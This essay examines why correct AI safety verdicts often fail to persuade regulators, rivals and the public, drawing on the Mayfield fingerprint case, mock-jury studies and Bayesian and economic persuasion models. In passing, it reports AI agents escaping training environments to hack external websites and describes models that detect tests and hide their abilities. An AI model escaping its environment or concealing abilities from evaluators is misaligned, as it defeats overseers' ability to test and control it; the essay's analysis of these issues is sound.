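# When an AI safety judgment must persuade a skeptical audience

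## Why a correct safety verdict can fail to convince

An AI safety verdict is a conclusion that somebody announces after examining an AI system or something it may have produced. The verdict might be that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that one company's software agent caused a break-in, or that a photograph came from an image generator. It may come from a company, an outside evaluator, a government body, a platform or detection software. Few verdicts have any effect unless other people act on them. A legislator has to vote, a rival company has to hold back a product, or a reader has to stop sharing a picture, and these people often doubt the claim, the source or both.

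A correct verdict can fail to persuade the people who matter while a wrong one succeeds, as happened in the spring of 2004. After the Madrid train bombings of March 11, the FBI Laboratory matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. In mid-April the FBI learned that the Spanish National Police had compared the same prints and declared the result "negative", which was correct. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later found that the FBI examiners had declared themselves "absolutely confident" before learning why the Spanish disagreed. A federal investigator traveled to Madrid to persuade the Spanish police, as OODA Loop (2004) reported that May. American officials came away believing that they had succeeded, but the Spanish had agreed only to look again. The FBI's affidavits described the meeting so ambiguously that a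 judge apparently concluded that Spain now accepted the match. The authorities arrested Mayfield on May 6 and held him for two weeks, according to *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (Ryan, 2006). They released him after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian national.

The FBI's mistaken fingerprint match in the Brandon Mayfield case was understandable. As many as ten points on the two prints corresponded, which the Inspector General called extraordinarily rare. But the FBI also stood by the match after another laboratory flatly contradicted it, partly because fingerprint identification had a strong reputation. The FBI Laboratory had called it the "gold standard for forensic science", and many examiners claimed an error rate of zero. A court-appointed examiner made things worse by also endorsing the match. Even after the error was known, the FBI noted in its *Statement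 on Brandon Mayfield Case* that an outside expert had independently confirmed the result.

### Three settings

Findings about dangerous capabilities come largely from the companies that build the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) collected several from that spring. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Outside evaluators also issue such findings, as do government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to which companies voluntarily submit models. Those who must be convinced are mainly regulators and legislators, who could make precautions compulsory, and rival companies, which would have to match them. If they are not convinced, the company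 that found the danger bears the burden of caution alone, and a competitor can release a similar model without precautions.

The wording of these findings makes it harder to persuade a skeptical audience. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. A company that reports such a finding is asking its audience to bear the burden of precautions against something nobody has shown to exist.

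Incident attribution means identifying which system caused a harm and who is responsible for it. The account may come from the company that ran the system, the victim or an investigator. Either the accused party has to accept it, or a court or regulator has to accept it over that party's objection. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions AI agents that got out of their companies' training environments and hacked into external websites, including the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If a correct account of such an incident fails to persuade, the victim may go without redress and the fault may stay in the system. A wrong account that persuades leads to someone being blamed for a harm they didn't cause, as Mayfield was.

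The most familiar safety verdicts are content labels, which platforms, fact-checkers and detection tools issue in the thousands. Their audience is everyone who sees the item, including the person who posted it, who may dispute the label. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's detector had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were not, and Google updated the tool. Rejecting a correct label lets a fake keep circulating, but users who accept a wrong one throw away real evidence.

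In March 2026, rumors spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in an Iranian missile strike. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself ordering coffee. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that users ran the video through the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9 percent probability of AI generation, and cited that figure as proof of his death. Grok, the chatbot on X, also called the video a deepfake in a reply that NDTV quoted. The video was real. PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu to earlier footage of the café, and the forensic firm GetReal Security found no sign of AI, although a second team of analysts got mixed results. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), said the risk from AI-made video "cuts both ways".

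### Three reasons for disbelief

Some people find the claim unlikely. Bommasani and colleagues point out that experts who look at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control reach very different forecasts, with some putting such harms decades away and others within months. These experts can disagree without thinking each other dishonest or inept. More evidence about the disputed claim, such as a demonstration, a controlled trial with novices or a documented incident, might change their minds.

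Other people doubt that the source can do what it claims. Google's Gemini chatbot can check a file for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, but Lead Stories (2026) found that its answer depended on what the user had uploaded earlier in the same chat. After an image without the watermark, Gemini missed the watermark in a video that had one. Blachez and colleagues, who audited five detectors for the rating company NewsGuard, found that at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of 45 images, partly because the industry has not agreed on what counts as AI-generated. The tools flagged anywhere from 27 to 93 percent of real photographs with light AI retouching. Tests of dangerous capabilities raise similar doubts. Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc", and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use,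 so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The remedy for such doubts is a track record of published results, including errors, on cases whose right answer is known.

People may also doubt a correct verdict because they distrust the motives of those giving it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models were dangerous and needed regulation, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the companies seemed to be courting public favor and setting the terms of their own oversight. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and the White House adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) groups the suspicions into three kinds: that the companies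 are hyping their product, that they want to distract from present harms, and that they hope for rules that shut out competitors.

Alexander replies that researchers with no tie to the companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to profit from. This reply suits a doubt about motive because it shows that people who had nothing to gain from the verdict also reached it. It does less to address the other two doubts. A reader who comes to believe the executives are sincere may still think they are mistaken.

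Suspicion of motives also exists between groups of experts. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, by how they treat each other. They put 95.4 percent under "disengagement" and only 32 papers under "radical confrontation", which can include accusing the other side of malign intent. The 95.4 percent is weak evidence of distrust, because a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to mention the other field. Still, it suggests that few researchers in either community routinely check or vouch for the other's verdicts.

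A remedy does little if it addresses the wrong doubt. More tests by the same company will not reassure someone who thinks the company is seeking favorable rules, and even a fully independent auditor adds little if the test itself is unreliable. Netanyahu's office kept releasing new footage to counter the rumor that he was dead, but more video from the same source did not address the reasons the rumor persisted. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) explains that three videos failed to settle the question because viewers were already suspicious, the AI tools they consulted gave wrong answers, and amateurs misapplied forensic techniques.

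### How far the evidence moved someone

To compare methods of persuasion, researchers need a measure of movement. Forensic science has one, which Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, set out in a review of 17 papers. Let H₁ be the claim, H₂ the rival claim that it is false, and E the evidence. A person's *prior odds* are how probable they think H₁ is relative to H₂ before they consider E, and their *posterior odds* are the same comparison afterward. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem connects them:

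p(H₁|E) / p(H₂|E) = [p(H₁) / p(H₂)] × [p(E|H₁) / p(E|H₂)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

That is how a person ought to update. To find out how they did update, an experimenter asks for their odds before and after, and divides:

effective likelihood ratio = posterior odds ÷ prior odds

In the NewsGuard audit, the detector AI or Not flagged all 15 photographs that the auditors had heavily altered with AI and 1 of the 15 authentic ones, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 15. A flag was therefore 15 times as likely for an altered picture as for an authentic one, which is a likelihood ratio of 15. (Fifteen pictures of each kind is a small sample, and one more false alarm would have halved the ratio.) Suppose a user thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a picture is altered, or odds of 1 to 3. A flag should raise those odds to 15 to 3, or 5 to 1, which is a chance of about 83 percent.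 If the user distrusts detectors and moves only to even odds, the odds have tripled, so the flag's effective likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 15.

The arithmetic also helps separate doubt about the claim from doubt about the source. Doubt about the claim is reflected in the prior odds. A user who starts at odds of 1 to 999 and gives the flag its full weight still ends at about 1.5 percent, and can reasonably remain unconvinced. Doubt about the source affects the likelihood ratio, since a listener who thinks the source would have announced the same verdict whether or not it was true has reason to treat the ratio as close to 1. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of doubt if they record only whether people ended up believing the verdict.

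In the studies that Morrison and colleagues review, a presented ratio of one million often produced a median effective ratio below ten. Some of this shrinkage probably reflects doubt about competence. In one experiment, people gave the same stated ratio less weight when it concerned shoe marks than when it concerned DNA, and the reviewers suggest that participants may have assumed a limit to how strong shoe-mark evidence could be.

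None of this measures whether a verdict is true. Another detector in the audit, ScamAI, flagged 12 of the 15 altered pictures but also 6 of the 15 authentic ones, so its flag had a likelihood ratio of only 2. That flag should raise the user's odds that a picture is altered from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, a 40 percent chance. A user who jumps to 5 to 1 shows an effective ratio of 15, which looks like very successful communication but means the user has misjudged the evidence. False labels can also be very persuasive. Fortune (2026) described people online criticizing a genuine Monet that someone had presented as AI-generated, and concluded that they were responding to the label rather than the painting.

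A good method of persuasion should produce a high effective ratio when the verdict is true and a low one when it is false. A confident tone or an official seal that adds the same weight to every verdict would have helped the FBI, which was wrong in 2004, as much as the Spanish police, who were right. A study that shows people only correct verdicts can reveal what persuades them, but not whether the same technique would also have convinced them of a wrong one.

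### What other fields can lend

Few experiments test AI safety verdicts directly, so much of the useful evidence comes from neighboring fields. Forensic scientists have long had to report technical findings to jurors who cannot repeat the analysis and who hear the opposing side attack it. Research on risk communication covers warnings about harms that have not yet happened, often from a company or government that the public distrusts. Labeling studies are the closest match, since many of them test the actual notices that platforms attach to posts.

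The comparison with forensic evidence is weakest for dangerous-capability findings. DNA analysis rests on settled methods, and an expert can attach a defensible number to a match. Nobody can yet do that for the claim that a model would help a novice build a weapon. This difference is one of degree, since fingerprint examiners also thought their method was settled. A trial also has a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome, who must hear the evidence and decide. A company's finding about its own model goes to competitors, investors and politicians, most of whom have a stake, and any of them can ignore it. Even a neutral judge depends on an honest account of whether the experts agree, which the judge in Mayfield's case did not get.

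A correct safety verdict may fail to convince mainly because evaluators have few chances to build a track record. Laboratories compare so many fingerprints, and platforms label so many posts, that someone can count the errors and publish a rate. Developers, by contrast, test a frontier model for a few weeks or months and then replace it. If the safeguards work, the predicted harm never occurs, so evaluators can't point to it as proof that they were right. Policymakers then face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

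## How much a distrustful listener should change their mind

Suppose a company announces that its new model could help a novice build a weapon, and a listener thinks there is a probability *m* that the company would have announced danger whatever its test showed. If *m* is 0, the listener can treat the announcement as a plain report of the result, but if *m* is 1, the announcement is no evidence of what the test showed.

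Say the test detects 90 percent of real dangers and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the model is dangerous, the announcement can come about in two ways: the company would have made it regardless (probability m), or the company reports honestly and the test came out positive (probability (1 − m) × 0.9). If the model is safe, the honest route has a probability of only (1 − m) × 0.05. The likelihood ratio of the announcement is therefore

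likelihood ratio = [m + (1 − m) × 0.9] / [m + (1 − m) × 0.05]

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9.

| Listener's m | False-alarm rate of the test | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.9 | 17.4% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 3.2 | 26% |

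If a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the company would have announced danger whatever the test showed (m = 0.5), removing every false alarm from the test raises their belief that the model is dangerous by less than one percentage point. Halving m raises it by almost ten. At m = 0.5, a safe model would lead to an announcement of danger 52.5 percent of the time, and the test's own errors account for only 2.5 of those points. Even a flawless test would not help much, because the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/m. A small suspicion also lowers the listener's belief considerably, from 67 percent at m = 0 to 51 percent at m = 0.05.

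The value of m describes the listener, and the company may in fact be scrupulous. In that case the correct ratio for the announcement is 18, but the listener gives it 1.8 without making any mistake in reasoning. A correct verdict can therefore barely change a sensible person's mind. For this reason, some proposals, such as changing who pays auditors or proving cryptographically that a test ran as described, are meant to lower m without changing the test.

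*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, gives a more general rule for evidence that reaches a listener through a witness. The rule uses the probability that the witness reports the evidence when it exists and the probability that they report it when it doesn't. The formula above sets the first to 1 and the second to m. Lowering the first probability accounts for a witness who may hide evidence.

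### Admissions and second sources

A listener may expect a company to deny danger, with probability *d*, whatever its test shows. The company then announces danger only if it is reporting honestly and the test came out positive. The probability of that is (1 − d) × 0.9 if the model is dangerous and (1 − d) × 0.05 if it is safe. The (1 − d) cancels, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 18 for any d below 1. An admission against interest is so persuasive because the bias that makes the company's denials less credible does not weaken its admissions. With d at 0.5, a verdict of "no danger" lowers the listener's probability of danger from 10 percent to about 6 percent, whereas the same verdict from an honest source would lower it to about 1 percent.

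*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) finds the same pattern when the source chooses its words strategically. In the paper's model, the source delivers an honest report with some probability and otherwise sends whatever message suits it. A message the source would never choose for its own advantage must have come from the honest report, so the listener can take it at face value.

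How much an AI company's warning should persuade a listener depends on which way the listener thinks the company is biased. Someone who believes that companies cover up dangers should raise their belief to 67 percent after a warning from the developer. Someone who gives even odds that the company would hype its product regardless should raise it only to 17 percent. A listener who suspects both, and puts 25 percent on hype and 25 percent on a cover-up, should give the warning a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and end at 22 percent. Critics can therefore accuse the same company of exaggerating and of concealing without contradicting themselves, but their suspicion of concealment does not make the warning stronger evidence.

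A second source helps if its motives are separate from the first's. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, independence requires that each report depend on the fact it concerns and be unaffected by the other reports. If two companies each have an m of 0.5, for unrelated reasons, and run separate tests, their ratios multiply to about 3.3 and the listener reaches 27 percent. If the listener instead thinks both companies want the same regulations, so that either both would announce danger regardless or neither would, the joint ratio is 1.8. That is the same as for one company, and a third or fourth company with the same motive would not raise it.

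### What a strategic source would choose to say

So far we have treated m as a number the listener already has. Economists derive it from what the source wants, assuming the listener knows what that is. They have four main accounts of how persuasion works under those conditions, and each relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for AI evaluators.

Cheap talk is a claim that the sender loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when a well-informed sender's interests differ from the listener's, the sender conveys only coarse information, dividing the range of possible facts into intervals and revealing only which one contains the truth. For example, a company might credibly call a risk "high" or "low" but be unable to credibly give a number. If the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is,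 even this coarse information doesn't get through. Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if one message worked better than the others, the sender would send it every time, and the listener would learn nothing from it.

That is the case of m = 1, and it is roughly how the harshest critics hear AI companies. But when a company warns about its own product, it can bring on regulation and delay sales. Listeners also don't know what the company wants. It may gain from seeming powerful and lose from seeming reckless, and outsiders disagree about which matters more.

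In theories of voluntary disclosure, the source can stay silent but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. A salesman with the best possible data will show it. Buyers then assume that any silent salesman has something worse, so a salesman with the next-best data gains by showing it too, and so on until only those with the worst data stay silent. Buyers therefore treat silence as very bad news, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". By this logic, a regulator should assume the worst about a developer that publishes no results on biological weapons.

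Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure is costless and the buyer can detect withholding. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer is withholding a result or never ran the test, and publishing a dangerous finding can help attackers and competitors. Even in lower-stakes settings, silence is an unreliable sign of bad news. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

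Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models how competition affects whether laboratories disclose hazards. Every warning in the model comes with verifiable evidence, so nobody doubts the danger. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may also take a warning as a sign that the laboratory may be ahead, and may speed up in response. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In one numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with a proven hazard report it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced laboratories with identical evidence. Many silent laboratories are therefore withholding evidence of a hazard, and a regulator who took silence as a sign of safety would be wrong most often about the most capable ones.

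Ding also shows that if a laboratory accepts a disadvantage to issue a warning, and its only gain is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, a listener can infer that the warning reduces risk on balance, even counting the rival's acceleration. The inference fails if the laboratory gets an outside reward, which for Ding includes publicity. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", in effect claiming that Anthropic had such a reward.

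Costly signals generally have this weakness. A source can lower m by accepting a loss only if the loss exceeds what an insincere source stands to gain. Delaying a release is expensive, but a listener who believes that warnings attract investors may still see the delay as an advertising cost.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could use costly signals to convince rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One option is to constrain itself, for example with a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. They see two obstacles. The gains from breaking the promise may far exceed the penalty once the technology exists, and the people who made the promise may change their aims or be replaced. Both obstacles seem to apply to a company that promises to stop if its tests find danger. The company makes this promise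 before stopping becomes expensive, and the listener has to guess whether it will still stop afterward.

In Bayesian persuasion, unlike cheap talk, the source chooses a test in public and must publish the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The investigation that best serves the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then leaves the judge at even odds, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, knowing that half of those convicted are innocent. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, so a listener who is satisfied that m is 0 still needs to ask who designed the test.

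The commitment assumption fails here because an AI developer can usually rerun a test with different prompts and publish the run it prefers. Suppose a source that wants to announce danger runs the example test up to five times, with independent errors, and reports only a positive result. A safe model will then produce a false alarm 23 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 4.4, and a listener who knows this should raise their probability of danger only to 33 percent. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who repeats an experiment and discloses a single outcome can sometimes do as well as one bound to publish, though often with a very different experiment. A listener can allow for this selection only if they know how the sender selects, and people outside a laboratory rarely know how many runs there were.

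Between full commitment and pure cheap talk, a slight loss of trust can make a large difference. Lipnowski and colleagues illustrate this with a head of state who uses a central bank's report to attract investment. A firm thinks the economy is as likely to be good as bad, and will invest heavily only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good. If the bank is certain to report honestly, a fairly vague report is enough to win heavy investment half the time. If the chance of honesty is two-thirds, the leader has to commission a report that fully reveals the state of the economy. Below two-thirds, no report can make the firm 75 percent sure, so the leader gives up on informing it. A legislator's vote has a similar threshold. An evaluator who has lost some trust may therefore need a test that could embarrass whoever commissioned it, and if trust falls a little further, no test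 may be enough to persuade the legislator.

None of the four accounts treats the tested object as having interests, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that AI evaluation may deserve its own theory for this reason. Such strategic behavior weakens reassurances much more than warnings. In the worked example, if models hide their abilities well enough to cut the detection rate from 90 to 50 percent, a finding of danger from an honest source still raises belief that the model is dangerous from 10 to 53 percent. A finding of safety lowers that belief only to about 5.5 percent, compared with 1 percent before.

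### How reasonable people can move apart

Two people can hear the same evidence and end up further apart than they began. Lord, Ross and Lepper made this famous in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became more convinced that it doesn't. Psychologists long saw this as nothing more than bias. In 1982 Ross and Anderson wrote that such polarization was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

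Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give an example in which the same evidence rationally moves two people further apart. Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks that most experts disagree with her. Bob's beliefs are the reverse. They both see two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both assume that a study finds the truth 90 percent of the time if the expert consensus is right, but only half the time if the consensus is wrong, because the researchers are biased. Each therefore has equally good grounds to dismiss the unwelcome study as a product of bias. Under these assumptions, Bayes' theorem raises Alice's confidence in deterrence from 80 percent to about 88 and lowers Bob's from 20 to about 12.

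The same thing happens with safety verdicts when listeners disagree about whom to trust. Suppose a company announces that its model is dangerous, and an outside critic who ran a separate test of the same quality announces that it is safe. Two listeners each start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The first trusts the company completely but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the critic would deny danger whatever the test showed. The second trusts the critic completely but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the company would announce danger whatever its test showed. After hearing both announcements, the first listener should be at 53 percent and the second at 2 percent. They started with the same estimate and reasoned the same way, so going over the test results with them again would not bring them to agree.

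Lord and colleagues had anticipated part of this defense. According to Jern and colleagues, they accepted that people may reasonably judge a study more harshly when it conflicts with what they already know, but objected to people then using the studies to strengthen that same prior belief. Jern and colleagues answer that this can be correct, because if two results can't both be right and one is probably spurious, the other still counts as evidence. They do not claim to know that the 1979 participants reasoned this way.

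Their own experiment gave what they call "qualified support". They showed 417 people how common four diseases were and then two contradictory test results for a patient. When one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one in the opposite class, the right response was to become more certain. In that case, 43 percent did so, compared with 22 percent in a control group. Both figures come from participants whom the researchers had reminded that the two tests could not both be accurate. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain.

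Dorst objects in *Rational Polarization* that Bayesian accounts of this kind can't justify polarization that people can predict. A standard Bayesian's current belief must equal their best estimate of what they will rationally believe later. Alice may become more convinced, but if she could have predicted that, she should have raised her belief already. Someone who knows in advance that every statement by an AI company will deepen their distrust is violating the theory.

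Polarization is also uncommon. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a follow-up to the 1979 study, concluded that genuine polarization was "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) found no evidence in three large survey experiments that people hardened their views after receiving unwelcome information. *Confronting Core Issues* used GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held position and found polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. An evaluator therefore has more reason to expect a hostile audience to change its mind too little than to move in the wrong direction.

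### Warnings that seem not to come true

A warning changes what people think of its source as well as the danger. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives a simple example. If you tell me that the Earth is flat, I should find the claim slightly more likely than before and you less reliable.

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company always announces danger, and otherwise takes it to be honest. Each new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the test is the same as before. The first warning raises the listener's belief that the model is dangerous to 41 percent. It also raises m, the probability that the company always announces danger, from 0.10 to 0.45, because an honest company would rarely have had reason to warn. A second warning, about the next model, therefore raises belief in that model's danger to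 only 18 percent, and a third, about the model after that, to only 11 percent, even though no warning has yet turned out to be false.

If the listener learns that the first warning was a false alarm, m rises further, to 0.69. If events confirm the warning, m falls back to 0.11. More often, the company adds safeguards and nothing visible happens. A listener who thinks a dangerous model would certainly have caused harm despite the safeguards will count this as a false alarm. One who thinks the safeguards would prevent the harm four times in five should put m at 0.48, barely higher than after the warning. How much an uneventful year raises m therefore depends largely on whether the listener believes the safeguards worked, and that claim needs its own evidence.

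In this model, a company can reduce the listener's distrust by announcing good news when it has some. A source that always warns of danger would never declare an AI model safe, so a single such declaration brings m to 0. In reality, a shrewd source might occasionally declare a model safe to appear honest, so the gain would be smaller. Still, companies that publish only their alarming results give up the easiest way to show their honesty.

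Distrust can also become permanent. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) analyzes learners who judge a source partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe, then use that judgment to interpret whatever the source tells them next. After repeated updates, they can end up trusting only sources that support the evidence they already accept. In the example above, the listener is close to this point after two warnings, when the company's m has reached 0.86. The company's third warning moves the listener's belief by only about one percentage point, even if it is the true one.

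### What the model predicts

Experiments and field data can contradict this account. To test it properly, researchers need to ask people how worried they are before and after the announcement, and what they think the source would have announced if the result had been different.

- A more accurate test should impress people who trust the source's motives and hardly anyone else. Halving the false-alarm rate raises belief from 67 to 80 percent when m is 0, and by less than half a point when m is 0.5.
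- The same warning should move people more when they think that it hurts the source. If they think the source profits from it, visible sacrifices should help only when they look larger than the profit.
- Confirmation by a critic or a competitor with opposed interests should count for much more than confirmation by another company in the same position.
- A run of warnings should lose force even before any of them has failed, and more slowly for a source that also publishes all-clears.
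- No warning should leave a listener less worried than before, because the ratio never falls below 1. If many people do react that way, as in the "weak evidence effect" known from jury research, they are doing something other than discounting for bias.

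## How mock jurors weigh forensic findings

Mock-jury experiments cover the most favorable case in the model above, in which the listener has little reason to suspect the source's motives. Most jurors don't distrust a fingerprint examiner's motives, so *m* should be close to 0, and the examiner's statements about the strength and reliability of the evidence should affect jurors a great deal. They often affect jurors less than Bayes' theorem implies, and some jurors change their beliefs in the wrong direction.

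Researchers usually recruit several hundred people online and give each of them a short summary of a trial. The facts are the same for everyone, but each person gets a randomly chosen version of the expert's testimony. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence than likelihood ratios* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) describes an experiment in which 738 people, nearly all in England, learned about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. The researchers asked them how likely it was that the evidence came from the defendant, how likely it was that he committed the murder, and whether they would vote guilty. Since only the testimony differs between groups, any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the testimony. Researchers who also ask for a probability before the testimony can calculate each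 person's effective likelihood ratio, which is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

Mock jurors judge fictional cases that have no right answer. If a wording lowers the share of guilty votes, it may have made people suitably careful or merely harder to convince. Many researchers therefore also vary the strength of the evidence and check whether people give strong evidence more weight than weak evidence.

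### Four ways to report the same finding

Suppose an examiner's observations are 1,000 times more likely if the defendant left the print than if someone else did. The examiner could report this in at least four ways.

| Format | What the expert tells the jury | How jurors can misread it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat match | The print matches the defendant's. | The method never fails. |
| Random-match probability | The prints match, and 1 person in 1,000 would match by chance. | There is 1 chance in 1,000 that someone else left the print. |
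| Numerical likelihood ratio | The observations are 1,000 times more probable if the defendant left the print than if someone else did. | The defendant is 1,000 times more likely than someone else to have left the print. |
| Verbal scale | The observations strongly support the view that the defendant left the print. | At the low end, "weak support" means evidence against. |

The random-match probability and the likelihood ratio are interchangeable only when two samples from one source always look the same, as with a clean DNA profile. In most other forensic fields, samples from one source vary, and Morrison and colleagues argue that experts in those fields should give the full ratio. Verbal scales use words to stand for ranges of ratios. *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) gives the British forensic providers' scale, in which "weak or limited" support means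 a ratio of 1 to 10, "moderate" 10 to 100, "moderately strong" 100 to 1,000, "strong" 1,000 to 10,000, "very strong" 10,000 to 1 million, and "extremely strong" anything higher. The boundaries are arbitrary, and a juror who hears only the word can't work out which range it stands for.

The misreadings of the two numerical formats are versions of the *prosecutor's fallacy*, in which a listener mistakes the strength of the evidence for the probability of the conclusion and ignores the prior odds. If 1 person in a million would match a DNA sample, more than 300 people in the United States would, and the DNA evidence alone can't distinguish the defendant from the rest.

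When an expert declares a match, stronger wording makes little difference to mock jurors. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, collected phrases from professional guidelines and real trials, including a former FBI supervisor's claim that the chance of two people having the same fingerprint was one in 10 to the 86th power. Participants gave about the same weight to a plain statement of a match as to a claim of near certainty. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* describes a similar result, although people gave less weight to a weaker conclusion that the science could better support.

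Jurors seem to treat testimony as either strong or weak. *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich, 2018) found that people treated a strong statistical match like an unqualified identification and discounted a weaker one, but otherwise didn't distinguish between match probabilities. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) tested the cautious wordings that judges impose on firearms examiners. Only the most cautious wording, that the examiner "cannot exclude the defendant's gun", reduced guilty votes.

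Mock jurors may also respond alike to numbers of very different sizes. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, ratios of 5 and 55 produced about the same average belief. Ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 produced a higher level of belief, but it was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that belief rises in a single step somewhere between 100 and 450. This is still a hypothesis, because nearly all the studies they reviewed compared only two values. If it is right, an AI evaluator who revises a risk estimate from "500 times" to "500,000 times" will persuade hardly anyone further, and readers may treat a five-grade risk scale as if it had two grades.

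### When weak evidence counts against itself

The weakest terms on the verbal scale cause a worse problem, because they can make evidence of guilt lower people's belief in guilt. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave 494 people a summary of a larceny trial with expert evidence of low, moderate or high strength, expressed either as a number or in words. When the expert gave a ratio of 4.5, people thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, as they should have. When the expert called the same evidence "weak or limited" support, they thought the defendant less likely to be guilty. Over half the participants reversed the evidence in this way, according to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers. In a second experiment,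 with 411 people, the reversal occurred again for evidence of guilt but not for evidence of innocence.

Distrust of the expert can't explain this, because discounting a ratio for bias never brings it below 1. Martire and colleagues favor an explanation based on jurors' expectations. Jurors may assume that a prosecutor with the right defendant would bring strong evidence. Suppose a juror thinks a "weak" report would appear in 10 percent of cases against guilty people and 30 percent of cases against innocent people. Hearing the word "weak" should then cut the odds of guilt to a third of what they were. That would be sound reasoning if the juror knew only that one word of the report, but the expert has already compared the two possibilities and found that the observations favor guilt. The number 4.5 makes this fairly clear, but jurors can easily hear "weak support" as a dismissal. This explanation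 would also account for the difference between evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence, since nobody expects the defense to have strong proof.

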